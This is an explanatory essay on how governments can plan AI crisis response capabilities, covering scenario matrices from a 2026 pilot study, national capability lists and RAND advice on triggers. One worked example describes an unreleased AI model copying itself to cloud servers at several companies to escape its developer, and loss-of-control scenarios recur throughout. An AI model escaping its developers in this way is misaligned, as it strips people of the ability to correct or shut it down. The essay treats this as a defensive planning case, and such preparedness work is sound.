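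People with nearly opposite forecasts support many of the same measures. This agreement is better evidence that the measures are robust than one group's assurance that its favourite policies are safe. People with different forecasts should disagree more about which measures to take first. Rebuilding trust in institutions could take decades, while a government can appoint someone within weeks to receive incident reports. Sarma and colleagues warn that many preparations will not be ready in time if the earliest forecasts are right, and they advise governments to start immediately on those they can finish quickly.

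Agreement in principle may not lead to spending either. In their 2026 Knight Institute follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss why governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience.

### National lists of response capabilities

The United States has already derived a national list of response capabilities from scenarios. It wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios in the mid-2000s, and the Department of Homeland Security published a Target Capabilities List based on them in 2007. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 of the 15 scenarios as related to terrorism. The other three were an influenza pandemic, a major earthquake and a major hurricane.

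That choice had much the same effect as a forecast that attacks were four times as likely as the other emergencies, though nobody had to claim this. A capability useful only after an attack would appear useful in 80 per cent of the scenarios, and one useful only in the other emergencies would appear useful in 20 per cent. The set of scenarios also stayed fixed, and according to Mengesha and colleagues it was still shaping the list long after the threats had changed.

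More recently, British officials reviewed the country's 23 response capabilities in the 2026 National Capabilities Assessment. For the first time, a dedicated team, supported by the Government Office for Science, challenged the results. The Cabinet Office reports that the government is dealing with the "systemic findings", but does not list them, so outsiders cannot tell which capabilities are weak. A separate review of local emergency planning covered subjects such as cyberattacks, telecoms and excess deaths, and helped departments find gaps between local and national plans.

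The national assessment measures readiness against reasonable worst-case scenarios. The public register leaves out a loss of control over AI. If the assessment's scenarios do too, the country could score well even if nobody has asked who can order a model to be switched off. The government is reviewing its risk assessment method, including whether to consider several scenarios for each risk, and plans to start applying the lessons in 2027.

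### A pilot for AI crises

Mengesha and colleagues want to supply the missing AI scenarios. Their August 2026 pilot covers four classes of threat. For each class, they chose three yes-or-no questions, which they call axes, and looked for a scenario for each combination of answers.

| Threat class | Axes |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Is access to the AI concentrated in few hands? Is the harm tangible? Has the AI begun to improve itself? |
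| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? Are they authorised to use the AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biology | Does someone intend the outcome? Are they authorised? Is access concentrated? |
| AI and cyberattacks | Does someone intend the outcome? Is access concentrated? Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three such questions give eight combinations per class, or 32 in all, although the finished set has 28 or 29 scenarios. When several scenarios fit a combination, the team preferred the more severe ones. It wanted variety and did not try to pick the most likely events.

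The team then listed 65 response capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as "contain" with "computing power". It had time to rate only 13 of them, at most twice each. With 28 scenarios, that covers 364 of the 1,820 possible capability-scenario pairs, or a fifth.

For each pair, raters answer three yes-or-no questions. Does the scenario create a need for this response capability? Could a competent government improvise it in time? Would the response fail without it? Raters also score the capability from 1 to 3 on its effectiveness and on the burden it places on other people.

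One of the paper's examples is an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud servers. The details and ratings below are invented to show the procedure. On Monday the developer gives the model wider access to its internal systems. On Wednesday the model copies itself to servers at one cloud company. The developer notices on Thursday and tells the government, and by Saturday copies are running at four more companies. The rater assesses the government's ability to cut off the copies' computing power.

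She looks for the earliest moment when the need exists, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the action could reach its target. The need begins on Wednesday, but under the rules she must assume that any earlier response capability, such as independent detection, is missing. The government therefore learns of the escape only on Thursday, so she rates a cut-off on that day. She scores its effectiveness as 3 because it would stop every copy, and counts it as necessary because nothing else would. She scores the cost to others as 2 because the cloud company's other customers would lose service for several days.

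To decide whether the government could improvise, she finds the last moment before the action becomes less effective or more harmful. By Saturday, a single order no longer reaches every copy. Without a legal power drafted in advance and a named contact at the cloud company, a government would probably not act before then, so she concludes that it could not improvise.

The matrix can then serve governments with different priorities. The table assumes a global catastrophe that falls short of threatening human existence.

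| Decision rule | What it requires | Cost to others scored 2 | Cost to others scored 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regret | At least partly effective, and no severe cost to others | Passes | Fails |
| Decisive only | Fully effective, and no severe cost to others | Passes | Fails |
| Do no harm | At least partly effective, with only money and effort at stake | Fails | Fails |
| Load-bearing | At least partly effective, with no substitute | Passes | Passes |
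| Worst case | The same, but only in scenarios that threaten human existence | Fails | Fails |

A score of 3 would be defensible, since the paper's definition of a severe cost includes harm to people who face little of the original risk. Patients whose hospital uses the same cloud company might qualify, so a single rater who counts them can remove the cut-off from two lists.

### What the pilot found

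Two forms of coordination, mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under most of the rules, so a government could start on them before it had agreed on its priorities. But when the team counted only fully effective measures, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios. Containing a deployed AI system qualified in 32 per cent, the highest share under that rule.

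Coordination may lead partly because it is described so broadly. "Mobilise institutions" would help in almost any crisis, just as an outline covers more futures than a storyline. If the team had divided it into separate tasks for the health department, the police and the energy regulator, each task would probably have applied to fewer scenarios.

Loss-of-control scenarios were the most demanding. In some of them, up to 12 of the 13 rated response capabilities had no substitute, and the team concludes that a government holding only some of these "may effectively hold nothing". If each of the 12 worked 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a government that held them all would still succeed only 28 per cent of the time. The finding depends on a few people's judgement that these capabilities have no substitute, so it is not secure, though it would be alarming if it were.

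The team also measured how often a government would need a response capability that it could not improvise. The figure was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power, but 38 per cent for biology and 36 per cent for cyberattacks, where existing institutions could handle more of the response. The official's problem falls under cyberattacks, the class with the lowest figure.

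Mengesha and colleagues checked their scenarios against the British government's five worlds of 2030 and found that each scenario could occur in at least two. They take this as a sign that the demand is robust, but it is a weak one because only 14 per cent of the scenarios fit the world of slow progress. A minister who expects slow progress could reasonably question paying to prepare for the other 86 per cent.

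The authors treat their rankings as tentative and acknowledge the method's limits. They rated the response capabilities themselves, often for actions no government has ever taken, and another team would have drawn up different scenarios. The scores are coarse, so they can be used to set an order of priority but not to divide a budget. They are also based on what a generic government would need, and the authors did not check what any real government has. The method identifies which capabilities to have but not when to invest in them, a limit the authors chose deliberately.

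A few detailed scenarios can reveal gaps that such a grid would miss. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used only three to look for gaps in the American government's readiness. In its loss-of-control scenario, worried employees at an AI company do not know whom in government to contact. The paper recommends a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies. A yes-or-no question about whether access to the AI is concentrated would not have revealed the need for one.

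### Choosing the triggers

Planners can use triggers to decide when to act. Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND in April 2026, recommend tying triggers to observable events. Their two examples are AI completing multi-week software projects on its own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. If either happens, planners should revise any plan that assumes slow progress.

They also advise taking security measures before a model is released, in response to what it can demonstrably do, whereas payments to displaced workers can wait for evidence from the labour market.

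Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically, and prefer triggers that start a reassessment. AI has already passed professional examinations, and tests that were meant to stay difficult for years have become too easy for it, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The right threshold is hard to choose in advance, and people argue about what it means when AI reaches it.

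For cheap measures this seems too cautious. Suppose a trigger starts an action that costs 2 units and avoids 100 in losses if the alarm is real. The action is worthwhile if more than one alarm in 50 is real, so officials could agree to take it automatically. If the action costs 40 units, more than two alarms in five must be real, and a review makes more sense. The review needs a deadline, because arguing about the evidence could use up the time the trigger was supposed to provide.

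Somebody also has to be able to observe the trigger. Outsiders can test whether a released model can finish a long software project, but only AI companies know how much of their research they have automated. Sarma and colleagues want companies to measure this in a standard way, but expect competition to make companies reluctant to share the results.

### What planners still have to predict

These methods reduce how much planners have to predict. For example, to prepare a power to cut off computing, a government needs to know only that a model might escape and what would stop it.

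The choices made before the ratings still involve a trade-off between detail and distance. None of the pilot's six axes covers how much warning a government would get, although warning time largely determines whether the government can improvise. The pilot would overstate the need for advance preparation if most of the chosen scenarios happened to unfold in days, and understate it if most took months. Adding speed as a fourth question would double the planned set from 32 scenarios to 64, and the team already lacked the time to rate four-fifths of its matrix.

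Without probabilities, each of the 28 scenarios counts for about 3.6 per cent of the result, however far-fetched it is, so the method is not neutral either. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that adding weights would bring back the forecasts they wanted to avoid. A government could at least calculate the ranking under several sets of weights and see which response capabilities stay near the top.

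Choosing the right scenarios matters more when a measure is expensive. The team suggests that governments name a lead institution for each class of AI crisis and check their standing contacts with AI companies and allies. Both steps cost little, and a government would hardly regret them even if it had planned for the wrong scenarios. A second laboratory system for a dozen hospitals is expensive and takes years to install. Before buying one, the official still needs to judge how likely a long outage is and whether the second system would survive whatever disabled the first.
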